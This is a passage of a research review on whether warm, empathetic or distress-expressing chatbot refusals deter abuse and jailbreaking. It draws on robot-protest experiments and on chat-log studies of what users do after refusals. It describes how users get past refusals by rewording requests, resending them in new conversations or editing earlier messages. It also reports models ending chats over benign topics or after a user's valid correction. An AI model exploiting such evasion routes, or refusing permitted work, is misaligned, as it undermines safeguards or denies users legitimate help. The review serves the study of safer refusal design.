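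The earlier samples were much smaller. Paranjape and colleagues give no group sizes, but their margins of about 4 to 7 points imply between 50 and 140 conversations per group if they are standard errors, as in the later paper. If they are 95% intervals, the groups were nearly four times as large. Small samples could easily explain the reversal between the question and avoidance, but not the difference in the redirect's results. Even if the margins are standard errors, the earlier data are compatible with a benefit of at most about 10 points from the redirect, and the later trial found 45.

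The detectors also changed. The earlier system recognized offenses from a list of banned phrases. The later one triggered the experiment only on common, overt offenses, then used a broader detector to count the offenses that followed. Overt offenders may be more likely to offend again, and a broader detector catches more of what they say, so both changes should raise the re-offense rate in every group. The rate did rise by 31 to 55 points in the four groups without a redirect, but it fell in three of the four groups with one.

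A detector could produce this pattern only if it affected redirected and unredirected conversations very differently. Perhaps the overt offenders in the later sample tended to repeat themselves when the bot left a silence but were easily distracted by a new topic. Or the team may have changed what the bot did on the turn after a bare refusal. Neither paper explains the conflict, and the 2021 paper does not discuss the earlier figures. The 45-point benefit therefore comes from one large trial, and the earlier trial contradicts it.

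The two sets of results agree better about warmth. In both, the groups with a redirect ranked in almost the same order. Using the name did best, empathy came second, and avoidance and confrontation were roughly level behind them. Empathy's earlier lead over avoidance was 12 points, but the margin of error may be just as large. The two samples may also overlap in time, so they are not two independent tests. Together, the results make it somewhat more likely that the empathetic script had a small real advantage, for whatever reason.

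### Guilt in the laboratory and ratings by onlookers

The Stanford team borrowed the idea of an empathetic reply from a laboratory study published in 2020. Its researchers assigned each participant a type of verbal abuse and had them talk in turn to three agents, one that avoided the abuse, one that showed empathy and one that retaliated. After each conversation, participants reported their anger, guilt and shame. They felt less angry and more guilty with the empathetic agent, and rated it the most capable. They rated the agent that avoided the abuse the least appropriate.

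In *Voices that Care Differently* (2022), two of the same researchers, Chin and Yi, later had 98 people talk to voice agents with two kinds of empathy. Other-oriented empathy, which in psychology means concern for the other person's feelings, drew the most positive responses overall. But about a third of participants preferred self-oriented empathy, which centers on the speaker's own feelings. If the agents' scripts followed that usage, the self-oriented version resembles expressed unease. The Stanford trial had no equivalent, and most behavioral evidence on unease comes from experiments with robots that protest.

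These experiments measured emotions, on the theory that guilt makes people less aggressive, but did not measure whether anyone stopped. People may also feel little guilt about abuse that a researcher told them to commit. Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019), in *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, raised this objection to an earlier experiment by Chin and Yi, and noted that another team had found such a setup produced unnatural conversations. In the field trial, 43.2% of people offended again after an empathetic reply and a redirect, which suggests that any extra guilt had a modest effect at best.

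Cercas Curry and Rieser instead asked onlookers to judge chatbots' replies to abuse. They sent 109 typical sexual remarks and insults to a range of chatbots, from Siri and Alexa to bots built for adult conversation, and collected 2,441 replies. Then 472 online workers rated how acceptable the replies would be in a workplace, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Polite refusals scored highest, averaging 0.480. Not answering scored 0.445, telling the user off 0.423, changing the subject 0.414 and insulting the user back 0.341.

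The preferences depended on the situation. After sexual demands, raters slightly preferred an evasive answer to a polite refusal. People aged 45 and over strongly disliked jokes as a response to harassment, while younger people thought they were among the better replies. The gap between the best and worst types of reply was smaller than the typical spread of scores for a single type.

The reply onlookers rated highest, the polite refusal "I'd rather not talk about that," did badly in the later field trial, where nine in ten people who heard it offended again. Changing the subject was rated lower but was followed by about half as many repeat offenses. The comparison is loose because some of the subject changes in the rating study were retorts such as "We were discussing you, not me." Still, raters were judging politeness, and a polite reply may do nothing to stop abuse.

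### Insults and jailbreaks

People who insult a chatbot usually need nothing from it. They may be angry, bored or showing off to friends, and they get what they want just by saying the insult. A jailbreaker, however, succeeds only if the model produces the forbidden output. Changing the subject can therefore distract someone from insulting a chatbot much more easily than from asking it for a working virus, because the person who wants the virus gains nothing from a chat about musicians.

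Frustration is a common reason for insults. *F*** You!* (Riquel, Brendel and colleagues, 2021), an online experiment with 201 people, found that frustration drove aggression toward chatbots, and that impulsive people tended to insult a bot severely when it made an error. In a sample of Chirpy Cardinal's conversations, the Stanford researchers found errors in 53% of the replies that its language model had generated. Some repeat offenders were therefore probably annoyed users with a fair complaint. The re-offense rate counts them the same way as bullies, so the trial doesn't measure selectivity.

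Insults and jailbreaks also differ in timing. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, searched 777,453 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M for phrases typical of each. Jailbreak phrases and other attempts to pressure the model appeared in 1.14% of opening messages but only 0.53% of second messages. Insults, threats and swearing became more common as conversations went on, reaching 1.25% by the twelfth message. Many jailbreak attempts were copies, with only 2,199 different texts among 6,403 flagged messages. These figures are rough because the search for swearing and insults produced many false alarms. But they fit the idea that insults often grow out of a conversation, while many jailbreakers arrive with a prepared text and so have less anger for a calming reply to reduce.

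Users of Zo, an earlier Microsoft chatbot, show a similar contrast. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) describes "raging" users, who cursed at the bot endlessly and said little else, and "manipulators", who tried to break it down and twist its words. The manipulators kept going regardless of Zo's responses. A few came back almost daily, built elaborate stories and noticed subtle changes after engineers updated the bot. Manipulators resemble determined jailbreakers more closely than people who shout at Alexa do.

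Sexual remarks fall somewhere between insults and jailbreak attempts. A person who tells a voice assistant to talk dirty wants output that it will not give, so "I'd rather not talk about that" is a real refusal. This makes the Stanford trial more relevant to jailbreaking than a trial of insults alone would be. Li, Soylu and Manning reported only combined rates, though separate results for sexual requests would have been especially useful.

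### Evidence from language models

No published trial appears to have repeated the Stanford design with a modern language model. The Reddit experiment was randomized, but its control group had no chatbot conversation, so it did not compare calming replies with flat refusals. Some participants tried to jailbreak or taunt the chatbots, which stayed calm and kept encouraging reflection. This sometimes brought the conversation back on track, and in many other cases the person gave up. Foote and colleagues suggest that consistently calm bots offer little reward to people looking for a reaction, but a flat refusal might have bored them just as quickly, since it offers no reaction either.

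Apologies looked less promising in chat logs from 2023. Zeng and colleagues examined 721,020 pairs of a model's reply and the user's next message, counting both insults and jailbreak attempts as hostile. Users sent hostile messages after 3.16% of replies containing an apology and 1.66% of other replies. Hostility was also more common after refusals. Both links weakened but did not disappear when the researchers accounted for whether the user had already been hostile.

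These logs cannot show that apologies provoke people, because models apologize when something has gone wrong, which itself annoys users. More than half of the apologies that the researchers checked came without any attempt to fix the problem, and the missing fix may be what annoyed people. Models that apologized more often received less hostility overall, the opposite of the pattern within conversations. Zeng and colleagues call for an experiment that randomly adds or removes the apology, which could separate these explanations.

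Some newer models withdraw from abusive conversations, which none of the Stanford scripts did. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, sent eight models a harmless task followed by increasingly abusive messages. By the fifth message, Gemini 3.1 Pro had announced an unconditional end to the task or conversation in 24 of 48 cases. Claude Fable 5 never did, but in 42 of 48 cases it stepped back while offering to help later. Grok 4.5 carried on with useful work in 44 of 48. The abusive user was a script that sent all five messages whatever the model replied, so the study cannot show which response would make a person stop. Zo's engineers had tried a timeout with real users, during which the bot refused to respond. It usually made raging users angrier, and they kept cursing at the bot.

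## Experiments with machines that object or show distress

None of the scripts in the Stanford trial had the chatbot claim to be upset. Experiments on whether people stop when a machine objects have mostly used robots, especially Nao, a small humanoid that can talk and gesture. In the two main sets of experiments, a hidden experimenter controlled the robot, and its distress was scripted.

### Switching off a robot that objects

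In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), 85 people, almost all students, spent about ten minutes with a Nao robot, planning a week of activities with it and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. An experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of the participants, chosen at random, the robot responded, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and added that it was scared it would never get light again. For the rest, it stayed silent.

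People counted as stopping if they never tried to switch the robot off. Of the 43 people who heard the objection, 13 (30%) left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 (2%) who heard no objection. The difference is 28 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13 to 43. Among people who switched the robot off, those who had heard the objection waited an average of 10.0 seconds, compared with 4.7 seconds for those who had not.

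This effect is much larger than the 3.4 points that empathy may have added in the Stanford trial, but the students had permission to switch the robot off and gained nothing by doing it, whereas a jailbreaker who stops loses the output they wanted. Even so, seven in ten of the students who heard the plea switched the robot off.

A bigger problem with applying the result to refusals is that the experiment compared the objecting robot with a silent one. The objection combined a request to stay on with a claim of fear, and nobody heard the request alone. Of the 14 people who left the robot on, eight felt sorry for it and six did not want to act against its will (some gave more than one reason). A robot that calmly asked to stay on might have persuaded those six just as well. A chatbot user who gets a refusal has already read a clear "no", so the useful comparison is between refusals that express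 unease and refusals that don't.

A robot's objections may have the least effect on the people who most need deterring. Participants with strongly negative attitudes toward robots took about the same time to press the button whether or not the robot objected. *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* (Strait, Contreras and Duarte Vela, 2018) compared 20 Twitter users who had sent an abusive message to one of two well-known robots with 20 who had sent an inoffensive one. In a sample of their surrounding tweets, 15% of the first group's were abusive, compared with 3% of the second group's. If people who abuse robots are more hostile in general, or were in a worse mood at the time, an experiment with cooperative students will overstate how well a plea works on them.

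### Ordering a robot to destroy its own work

In an experiment published in 2014, Briggs and Scheutz asked people to order a Nao robot to knock down towers of aluminum cans, one of which the robot had just built. About half of the people whose robot protested left that tower standing. When the robot did not protest, everyone had it knock the tower down.

In 2015, Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz followed this up with 42 students in *When Robots Object*. They compared spoken protests with protests written on a laptop screen, so their experiment is closer to a text chat than the others are. When first ordered to topple the red tower, the robot objected that it had just built it. After the second order, it pleaded that it had worked really hard. After the third, it said "Please, no," knelt with its head in its hands, and either sobbed aloud or displayed a crying emoticon. After the fourth, it shuffled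 over to the tower and obeyed.

Eight of the 21 people who heard the spoken protests (38%) left the red tower standing, compared with 11 of the 21 who read the written ones (52%). The difference could easily be due to chance. Briggs and colleagues write that speech probably makes people slightly more hesitant, but in their experiment fewer people spared the tower after spoken protests than after written ones. Every group in this experiment received a protest, so the evidence that written protests work depends on the earlier finding that nobody spared the tower without a protest.

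People's explanations also differed. All 11 who spared the tower after written protests gave a reason. Ten cited the robot's reluctance, and only one mentioned its crying posture. After spoken protests, four of the six who gave a reason cited the emotional display. In text, then, the objection itself may account for most of the effect, and a show of distress may add little.

Participants could easily avoid the red tower, because they had to topple only one tower and two others were available. Of the 29 people who turned to another tower after a protest, 13 later came back and had the red one knocked down. Switching towers resembles accepting a redirect in a conversation, so a change of subject is a poor sign that someone has given up.

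The protesting robot also kept refusing through three orders. Some people may have stopped because repeating themselves was tedious, or because the robot seemed unlikely to obey. Briggs and colleagues had no group in which the robot refused for just as long without showing emotion, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of distress from that of a firm refusal.

### A robot among passers-by

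A field observation from New Zealand is much less encouraging. *Too good to be true* (Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck, 2024) studied whether people become suspicious when a stranger offers them a free cookie and two dollars. In part of the study, a Nao robot made the offer on a university campus to people who did not know that researchers were involved.

Nine people touched the robot uninvited. Eight of them repeatedly pressed its power button, which 13 of Horstmann's students had chosen not to press. The robot responded, "Do not touch me." It gave a similar warning to people who stole cookies. Two people quickly walked away. Most of the others were amused and touched the robot more, until the experimenters had to tell them to stop.

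This does not show that the warning made things worse. Lebrun and colleagues noted the incidents only to keep track of the cookies and possible damage. They did not compare the robot with a silent one, so the same people might have kept pressing the button without the warning. "Do not touch me" is also an order that doesn't mention feelings, so it is closer to a flat refusal than to expressed unease. Many of the people who approached the robot were in groups and may have been performing for their friends. But they had chosen to bother the robot, and in that respect they resemble jailbreakers more than the laboratory participants do.

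Strait and colleagues write that people are generally unmoved by robots' pleas for sympathy, and cite four papers in support. One of the four is the tower experiment by Briggs and colleagues, in which 19 of 42 people gave way, so the general claim is too strong. Another is a study of children, *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots*, by Brščić and colleagues (2015). Strait and colleagues also cite it for an estimate that 8% of people physically abuse a robot, but that figure doesn't measure how many children stop when a robot asks them to.

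### The tenth time

Participants in the switching-off experiment heard one objection, and those in the tower experiment encountered only a few, but a determined jailbreaker might read ten expressions of unease in an evening. Whether the effect would persist with repetition depends on what causes it.

If people stop out of empathy, the effect should last as long as they believe in the machine's distress. A body may help them believe. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, showed each of 201 people a video of someone attacking one of three robots. Those who saw a two-legged or a humanoid robot reported more anger than those who saw a spider-like one. These participants only watched, however, and a chatbot has no body. By the tenth time it repeated the same sentence, its distress would look scripted. People can also pity a machine and carry on anyway. Horstmann and colleagues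 describe an earlier experiment in which every participant followed instructions to give a robot the strongest available electric shock, although many felt compassion for it.

Surprise should fade fastest, and the switching-off experiment hints at this. Half of the participants had spent their ten minutes with a chatty Nao that joked and mentioned its birthday, and the other half with a businesslike one. Among people who switched off an objecting robot, those who had met the businesslike version waited 14.4 seconds, compared with 6.2 seconds for those who had met the chatty one. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the sudden plea clashed with people's impression of the businesslike robot. The robot's earlier style did not significantly affect whether people switched it off, so surprise may delay people without changing their decision.

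A third possibility is that people follow social rules out of habit. According to the media equation, a theory from the 1990s, people automatically apply ordinary manners to machines, and most people consider it rude to insist after somebody objects. This habit doesn't depend on novelty or on believing that the machine is distressed, so it could still stop people the tenth time a machine objects. But the same habit should make people respect a plain, polite "no", in which case the unease adds nothing. It would also have the most effect on considerate people, including those with a fair objection, and the least on someone who sees the model only as a system to break into.

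Finding the protests entertaining would have the opposite effect. Lebrun and colleagues warn that each protest gives a person who wants a reaction a reason to try for another. A flat refusal repeated word for word soon becomes dull, but new expressions of distress could keep a tormentor interested for ten rounds or more. Designers therefore face a tradeoff, because varying the wording would make the distress more believable to sympathetic users but more entertaining to everyone else.

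### Claude's apparent distress

Chatbots in public use can show something like distress too. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had shown a consistent aversion to harmful tasks in pre-release tests, and a pattern of apparent distress with real users who wanted harmful content. It showed this apparent distress mainly when users kept making harmful requests or being abusive after it had repeatedly refused and tried to redirect them.

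This finding concerns what precedes the distress, and it cannot show whether distress deters anyone, because users had to persist before they saw it. Suppose that 1,000 people receive a flat refusal and 900 of them stop. The other 100 keep going until the fifth refusal, when the model expresses distress, and 80 of them continue. Without the distress, perhaps 95 would have continued, in which case it deterred 15 people. It would still appear to backfire in the logs, where 80% of people persist after distress and only 10% after a first flat refusal, because only the most stubborn tenth saw it. To measure the effect of distress, a company would have to wait until a user had persisted and then randomly choose whether the next refusal expressed it.

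Anthropic instead gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end such conversations in its consumer chat products, mainly as a precaution in case the models have interests that matter morally. It noted that the feature is also relevant to safeguards. The models may end a chat only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the conversation have failed, or when the user asks them to. Anthropic directs them not to end a chat when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

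The feature does little to hinder a jailbreaker. Users cannot add messages to the ended conversation, but they can immediately start a new one, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Editing also removes the later refusals, and Jordan's experiments suggest that this can change how the model responds. Anthropic called the feature an ongoing experiment, but its announcement includes no figures on how often Claude ends a chat or what people do next.

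### Refusing and leaving

In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) distinguish refusal, which is failing to comply with what the user intends, from bailing, which is leaving the conversation. They gave three open models ways to leave and had them continue real conversations from two public collections. The models left between 0.28% and 32% of the conversations, depending on the model and the method. The researchers think these rates are too high, partly because the models were continuing transcripts written by other models, and estimate the true range at 0.06% to 7%.

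The models left without refusing in up to 13% of the continued conversations, again before any correction. On a set of mostly harmful test requests, two Qwen models normally left without refusing in at most 2% of cases, but in as many as 34% after some jailbreaks. These rates are approximate because, for two of the three methods, the researchers multiplied separate estimates of how often the models left and how often they did not refuse. Still, the rates suggest that a jailbreak can suppress refusals without suppressing the tendency to leave. Letting models leave could therefore stop some attempts that rewording refusals would not, because in those cases the model would not refuse at all.

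However, a model that leaves the chat is harder on people with a fair complaint than one that says a request makes it uncomfortable, because they can no longer explain that it has misunderstood and have to start again elsewhere. Ensign and colleagues found that one Qwen model left after a user correctly pointed out its mistake, and its stated reason was that it no longer trusted itself to be accurate. It also left when users repeated a request after a refusal, which could be an attack or legitimate pushback. Other exits came in conversations about writer's block and normal bodily functions, and Ensign and colleagues worry that leaving over bodily functions could make people needlessly ashamed. Microsoft's Bing chatbot had an earlier version of the feature, and users complained that it ended conversations too often.

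Ensign and colleagues suggest gentler exits, such as short timeouts that lengthen with repeated offenses, or letting the model skip replies until an upset user calms down or changes the subject. Zo's timeout usually backfired, so these would also need testing on real people.

### Whether expressed unease is honest

Even if expressing unease reduced jailbreaks, developers would have to decide whether to let a model express unease for that purpose. Horstmann and colleagues scripted the robot's fear and debriefed their participants afterwards, whereas chatbot users get no debriefing.

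Anthropic says it is highly uncertain about the moral status of its models, now or in the future. Suppose a company in that position trains a model to write "that makes me uncomfortable" to discourage jailbreaks. The model will then write this whether or not it has anything resembling discomfort. The company would be making a claim about the model's inner state that it cannot verify and that it chose for its effect on users. Even if the claim were true, the company would be using it to manipulate people. The sentence would also make customers with innocent questions, such as the one buying a novel for her widowed friend, feel guilty about asking.

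One reply is that suppressing such statements could also mislead people. A company that trained its model to insist it was only software and minded nothing would also be deciding the answer in advance, with no better evidence. Ensign and colleagues point out that a model can express apparent distress, and even a wish to leave, and still have to respond to the user. Training models not to say such things might hide a problem without solving it, and would remove a source of evidence about models' preferences. That evidence is weak, and Ensign and colleagues call self-reports potentially unreliable, but researchers have few alternatives.

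This reply is a reason not to deny unease, but it does not require a model to mention unease whenever it refuses. A model could refuse without making any claim about its inner states and still discuss its uncertain feelings when a user sincerely asked. The reply also does not justify exaggerating distress to make someone stop. A company could limit the model to statements that tests can support. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 tended to end harmful conversations when it could, so "I would end this conversation if I could" would describe behavior the company had observed. "You are hurting me" would go far beyond the evidence, and if users came to see such sentences as a tactic, they would have reason to dismiss them even if a later model did suffer.

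## What chat logs show people doing after a refusal

Unlike the students, who gained nothing by switching off a robot, people in chat logs wanted something from the model. Nobody had told these people to keep asking or to stop. In the most careful analysis of such logs published so far, Kireyev estimates how much a refusal changes the chance that a person sends another message.

### A natural experiment

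Simply comparing people who got a refusal with people who got an answer is misleading, because models mostly refuse risky requests, and people who make risky requests often stop after one message whatever the reply. With Koala-13b, an early open model, people continued 21 percentage points less often after refusals than after answers. The gap shrank to 3 points once Kireyev adjusted for differences between the requests.

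Kireyev's solution relies on the randomness in models' replies. For example, ten conversations in the data contained the same request, word for word, for an episode in which a character from the film *Encanto* hypnotizes her cousin. All ten were with a November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, which refused nine times and answered once. Because the request was identical, it cannot explain a difference in what people did next, so the reply is the more likely cause.

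*The Instability of Safety* (2025) supports the premise that refusals depend partly on chance. It tested 876 harmful prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, under 20 random settings, and the model's decision varied for 32% of them. Kireyev's method yields little information from requests like the other 68%, which got the same decision every time, so its results describe borderline requests better than requests that a model always refuses.

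Kireyev used English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and from WildChat, whose users shared their chats in exchange for free access to OpenAI's models. He kept conversations whose opening message scored above 0.01 on OpenAI's moderation tool, a low threshold that removes plainly innocent requests. A language model then labeled each first reply as a refusal or not, and a second model's labels matched 89% of the time. The outcome was whether the user continued the same conversation. The effect of refusal is the share of refused conversations that continued, minus the share that would have continued if the model had answered.

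Nobody can observe that second share, so Kireyev had to predict it. He converted each opening message into 1,024 numbers that represent its content, so that similar requests have similar numbers, and added the moderation score. From these, statistical models predicted the chance of a refusal, *e*, and the chance that the person would continue after an answer, *m*. Let *Y* be 1 if the person did continue and 0 if not, and let *r* be the share of all conversations that the model refused. A refused conversation then contributes

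(*Y* − *m*) / *r*

and an answered one contributes

−[*e* / (1 − *e*)] × (*Y* − *m*) / *r*

For one of the refused *Encanto* requests, *m* was 0.293 and *r* was 0.1632. The person did not continue, so the conversation contributed (0 − 0.293) / 0.1632, or −1.80. The person who got the answer also stopped, which suggests *m* was too high for such requests. That conversation contributed a correction of +2.24. The factor *e* / (1 − *e*) gives the most weight to answered requests that closely resemble refused ones. The average over all 36,410 conversations with this model is −0.134, a fall of 13.4 points.

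The method fails if something missing from those numbers, such as a writing style typical of jailbreakers, affects both whether the model refuses and what the user does next. Kireyev calculated how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to explain away the difference between matched conversations. For six of his 13 main estimates, it would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal.

### How many people continued

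Kireyev studied 15 models, four of them in two separate groups of conversations, which gave 19 estimates. Thirteen were precise enough to interpret, and seven showed a statistically significant fall in re-engagement. The last two columns below follow from his published figures by simple algebra.

| Model | Change in points | 95% interval | Continue after an answer | Continue after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
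| GPT-4 (March 2023) | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 | 34% | 17% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 | 28% | 14% |
| Vicuna-33b | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 | 30% | 18% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 | 31% | 21% |
| GPT-4o, general traffic | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 | 18% | 10% |
| Vicuna-13b | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 | 30% | 22% |
| GPT-4o, extra risky requests | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 | 10% | 7% |

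At least about 80% of people sent no more messages in the conversation after a refusal, whatever its tone. A calming reply could therefore discourage only the remaining 20% or so from continuing, unless many of the others started again elsewhere.

The effect appears to shrink from one GPT-4 version to the next, but the intervals overlap so much that this could be chance, and the versions also had different users at different times. The two rows for GPT-4o show how much the users matter, since the same model's refusals lowered re-engagement by 7.6 points in one group of conversations and by 2.9 in the other.

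The other six estimates could not be distinguished from zero, for various reasons. One was for a version of Llama without chat training. Another, at −0.2 points, was for GPT-4.1-mini. Kireyev's figures imply that only about 2% of those users would have continued even after an answer, so the rate had almost no room to fall. The GPT-4.1-mini logs may also contain little ordinary chatting. They date from April to July 2025, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) left out all WildChat data from September 2024 onward to avoid most of the dataset's non-conversational activity.

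Kireyev's logs all date from April 2023 to July 2025, so the models in them are much weaker than current ones and may refuse differently. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that WildChat required no login, lacked the usual rate limits and attracted unusually many heavy users. The collection is therefore a poor guide to the average customer, but probably a better one to people who want to test a model's limits.

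### The users who kept pushing

One of the six unclear estimates was positive. After refusals by a GPT-3.5 model in WildChat, people were 8.2 percentage points more likely to continue (interval −5.9 to +22.2). Kireyev traced this to persistent users. In this group, 41% of the messages that followed a refusal were empty and made the model reply again, compared with at most 5.5% in any other group. When he compared only conversations from different internet addresses, the estimate fell to +1.9.

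If Kireyev had treated every conversation as independent, the interval would have been +6.0 to +10.3, and he would have concluded that refusals make people try harder. Accounting for repeat users made the interval more than six times as wide. A company that tests a calming reply on its own logs could make the same mistake and wrongly conclude that the reply helps or that it backfires, because a few obsessive users can outweigh thousands of others.

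### What the next message contained

Kireyev also had a language model sort 3,046 messages that followed refusals and 2,000 that followed answers. The percentages leave out empty messages.

| Next message | After a refusal | After an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats, rewords or refines the request | 58.3% | 82.8% |
| Escalates, for example with a jailbreak or threats | 19.5% | 6.5% |
| Changes the subject | 9.8% | 7.8% |
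| Complains without retrying | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Thanks, small talk or other | 4.3% | 1.9% |

The first row covers requests refined after an answer and after a refusal. Refining a request is a normal next step after an answer, such as asking for a longer version of a story, but after a refusal it means pressing for something the model has declined to give.

Escalation was three times as common after refusals, and complaints were eight times as common. The refusals may not have caused all of the difference. Kireyev matched messages for content in his main analysis but not in this comparison, and the refused requests probably included more jailbreak attempts.

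The percentages are also shares of different-sized groups, because fewer people continue after a refusal. Suppose they apply to the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Out of 100 people who get an answer, 34 continue and about two escalate. Out of 100 who get a refusal, 17 continue and about three escalate. The refusal would then halve the number of people who keep writing without reducing the number who escalate. It would be poorly selective, because the people who leave would mostly be those who were never going to attack the model. A calming reply that led even fewer people to continue could easily have the same flaw.

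Many retries are innocent. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes a student who asked ChatGPT to answer an interview question about their qualifications for a job in a student residence. ChatGPT replied that it had no personal qualifications. The student asked how they could answer the question themselves, and got an outline and a sample answer. When ChatGPT told another student that it could not see the pages of a coloring book, the student sent a one-word insult and left. Under Kireyev's categories, the first student would probably count as retrying and the second as complaining, although neither wanted anything forbidden.

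More recent logs also suggest that most people who reword a request are not attackers. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analyzed 249,834 conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from April and May 2026. An automated classifier found friction, which includes misunderstandings and wrong answers, in 49.7% of them. Users reworded or repeated their request in 22.3% of the conversations with friction, but adversarial intent was the source of the friction in only 0.6%. One cluster of users used urgency, emotional appeals or claims of authority to push past refusals, but Shao and colleagues do not say how large it was. Before sharing the data, Anthropic had also removed the conversations that broke its usage policies, fewer than 5% of the total, and these probably included those of the most determined jailbreakers.

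The same classifier rated 81.5% of users as blunt and only 0.9% as rude. Although half of the conversations had friction, users showed little open hostility for a calming reply to reduce.

Polite users can still have bad intentions. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that many of the messages praising the model in LMSYS-Chat-1M came from people attempting jailbreaks, who used praise to encourage it to go further. A trial that measured only whether users became friendlier after a warm refusal could count these attempts as evidence that the refusal worked.

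### Starting again elsewhere

Kireyev measures disengagement within a single conversation, so someone who opens a new one and sends the same request counts as having stopped. In one of his examples, a GPT-4 Turbo user sent nearly the same prompt in two conversations in the same month. The user abandoned the conversation in which the model refused and continued the one in which it answered. The refusal counts as having led to disengagement, even though the user made the request twice.

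In the three largest WildChat groups, both conversations came from the same internet address in 77% to 84% of the closely matched pairs, so many of the near-identical requests on which the method depends probably exist because someone sent them again. If a person keeps opening new conversations until the model answers, and then continues in that one, refusals will look very effective at ending conversations even though the person never gave up. Comparing only conversations from different addresses does not solve this, because each refused person may still have started a new conversation.

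*The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) tracks how people revise requests across conversations. The researchers extracted 275,635 requests for stories from WildChat and grouped those with largely the same wording. Within each group, they linked every request to the most similar earlier one, which produced 24,291 "edit trees" showing how people revised a request over time. In 94.2% of cases, the earlier version was in a different conversation, so studying persistence one conversation at a time would miss nearly all of these revisions.

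Among sensitive requests, 17% of those that followed a refusal were resends of the same text within two hours, compared with 8% of those that followed other replies. People who generate stories often want another version, so about half of the resends after a refusal might have happened anyway. But the 17% excludes reworded requests, so it understates how many people tried again in some form.

For the average user, about 36% of resends after a refusal avoided another refusal. Among people who retried both in the same conversation and in a new one, resends succeeded 7% of the time in the same conversation and 28% of the time in a new one. Deshmukh and colleagues did not randomize where people retried, and the models are old. But the difference matters for calming replies, because in a new conversation the earlier reply is no longer on the user's screen or in the model's input. A defense that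 persuaded people to leave the conversation, but not to drop the request, could lead them to retry in a new one, where resends succeed more often.

Some people leave the service. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) reports interviews with people who used chatbots for mental health support. One switched to Gemini after refusals from ChatGPT. Another came to accept a refusal as "just a machine trying to be safe." If neither wrote to ChatGPT again, the two cases would look the same in its logs.

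### Short and long refusals

Kireyev compared short refusals with long ones, which is the closest he came to comparing warm refusals with cold ones. He split the refusals of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo at their median length of 349 characters, or roughly 60 words. Short refusals cut re-engagement by 16.6 points and long ones by 9.6.

This fits the worry that fuller replies keep everyone talking, including attackers. A longer refusal gives the reader more to respond to, such as a reason to dispute or an alternative to accept. Delay probably doesn't explain the effect, since longer replies usually take longer to arrive and *Worth the Wait?* (2026) found that slower replies make people slightly less likely to continue.

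But this evidence is weak, and the 7-point difference could be due to chance. If the two estimates are treated as independent, its 95% interval runs from about −3 to 17. The model also determined the length of each refusal, and may have written more when the request was more complicated or the user more invested. Some long refusals probably contained partial help, which people rate much more highly than a bare refusal, and that help alone may make them want to follow up.

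The GPT-3.5 group showed the opposite pattern. Re-engagement rose by 14.3 points after short refusals (under 62 characters, or about ten words of standard text) and barely changed after long ones, although both intervals include zero. Kireyev links the rise to users who sent empty messages to get another reply. Short refusals may therefore discourage ordinary users but also be the easiest kind for persistent users to ignore.

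There is even less evidence on how people respond when a model expresses unease. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after a chatbot misrepresented its own sentience, the rest of the conversation was more than 50% longer on average. After a message expressing romantic interest, from the user or the chatbot, it was more than twice as long. But these were heavy users in long, absorbing conversations, not people facing refusals, and such messages may be a sign of an absorbing conversation rather than its cause. Still, a model that describes its feelings might give people a reason to stay and talk about them.

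Kireyev's method could provide better evidence. He points out that it works for any feature of a reply that varies by chance, such as length or hedging, so it should also work for warmth. A company could take requests that its model had refused many times, like the nine refusals of the *Encanto* episode, and compare what people did after sympathetic and unsympathetic refusals. The company would not have to experiment on anyone, and labeling cost Kireyev about 30 cents per 1,000 conversations.

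The main obstacle is that a model's tone may not vary enough to compare refusals with an apology to refusals without one. According to Li and colleagues, leading models apologized in nearly all of their refusals in early 2024 and in almost none two years later.

### Jailbreaks that come first

A calming refusal can only affect what happens after the model has refused, and many jailbreak attempts begin earlier. Deshmukh and colleagues found that in 83.1% of the edit trees containing a jailbreak prompt, the first request was already a jailbreak. They conclude that jailbreaking is usually a strategy people start with rather than a reaction to refusal. Consistent with this, Zeng and colleagues found that jailbreak phrases are most common in opening messages and that many attempts are copies of the same text.

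The 83.1% is probably too high because of how the researchers built the trees. They grouped requests whose openings shared at least half of their three-word sequences. If someone made a plain request, was refused and then wrapped the same idea in a long jailbreak text, the two messages would have too little in common, so the second would start a new tree and look like an opening move. People may also have learned from refusals on other days or other websites. These were requests for stories, often sexual ones, so people asking for a computer virus may behave differently.

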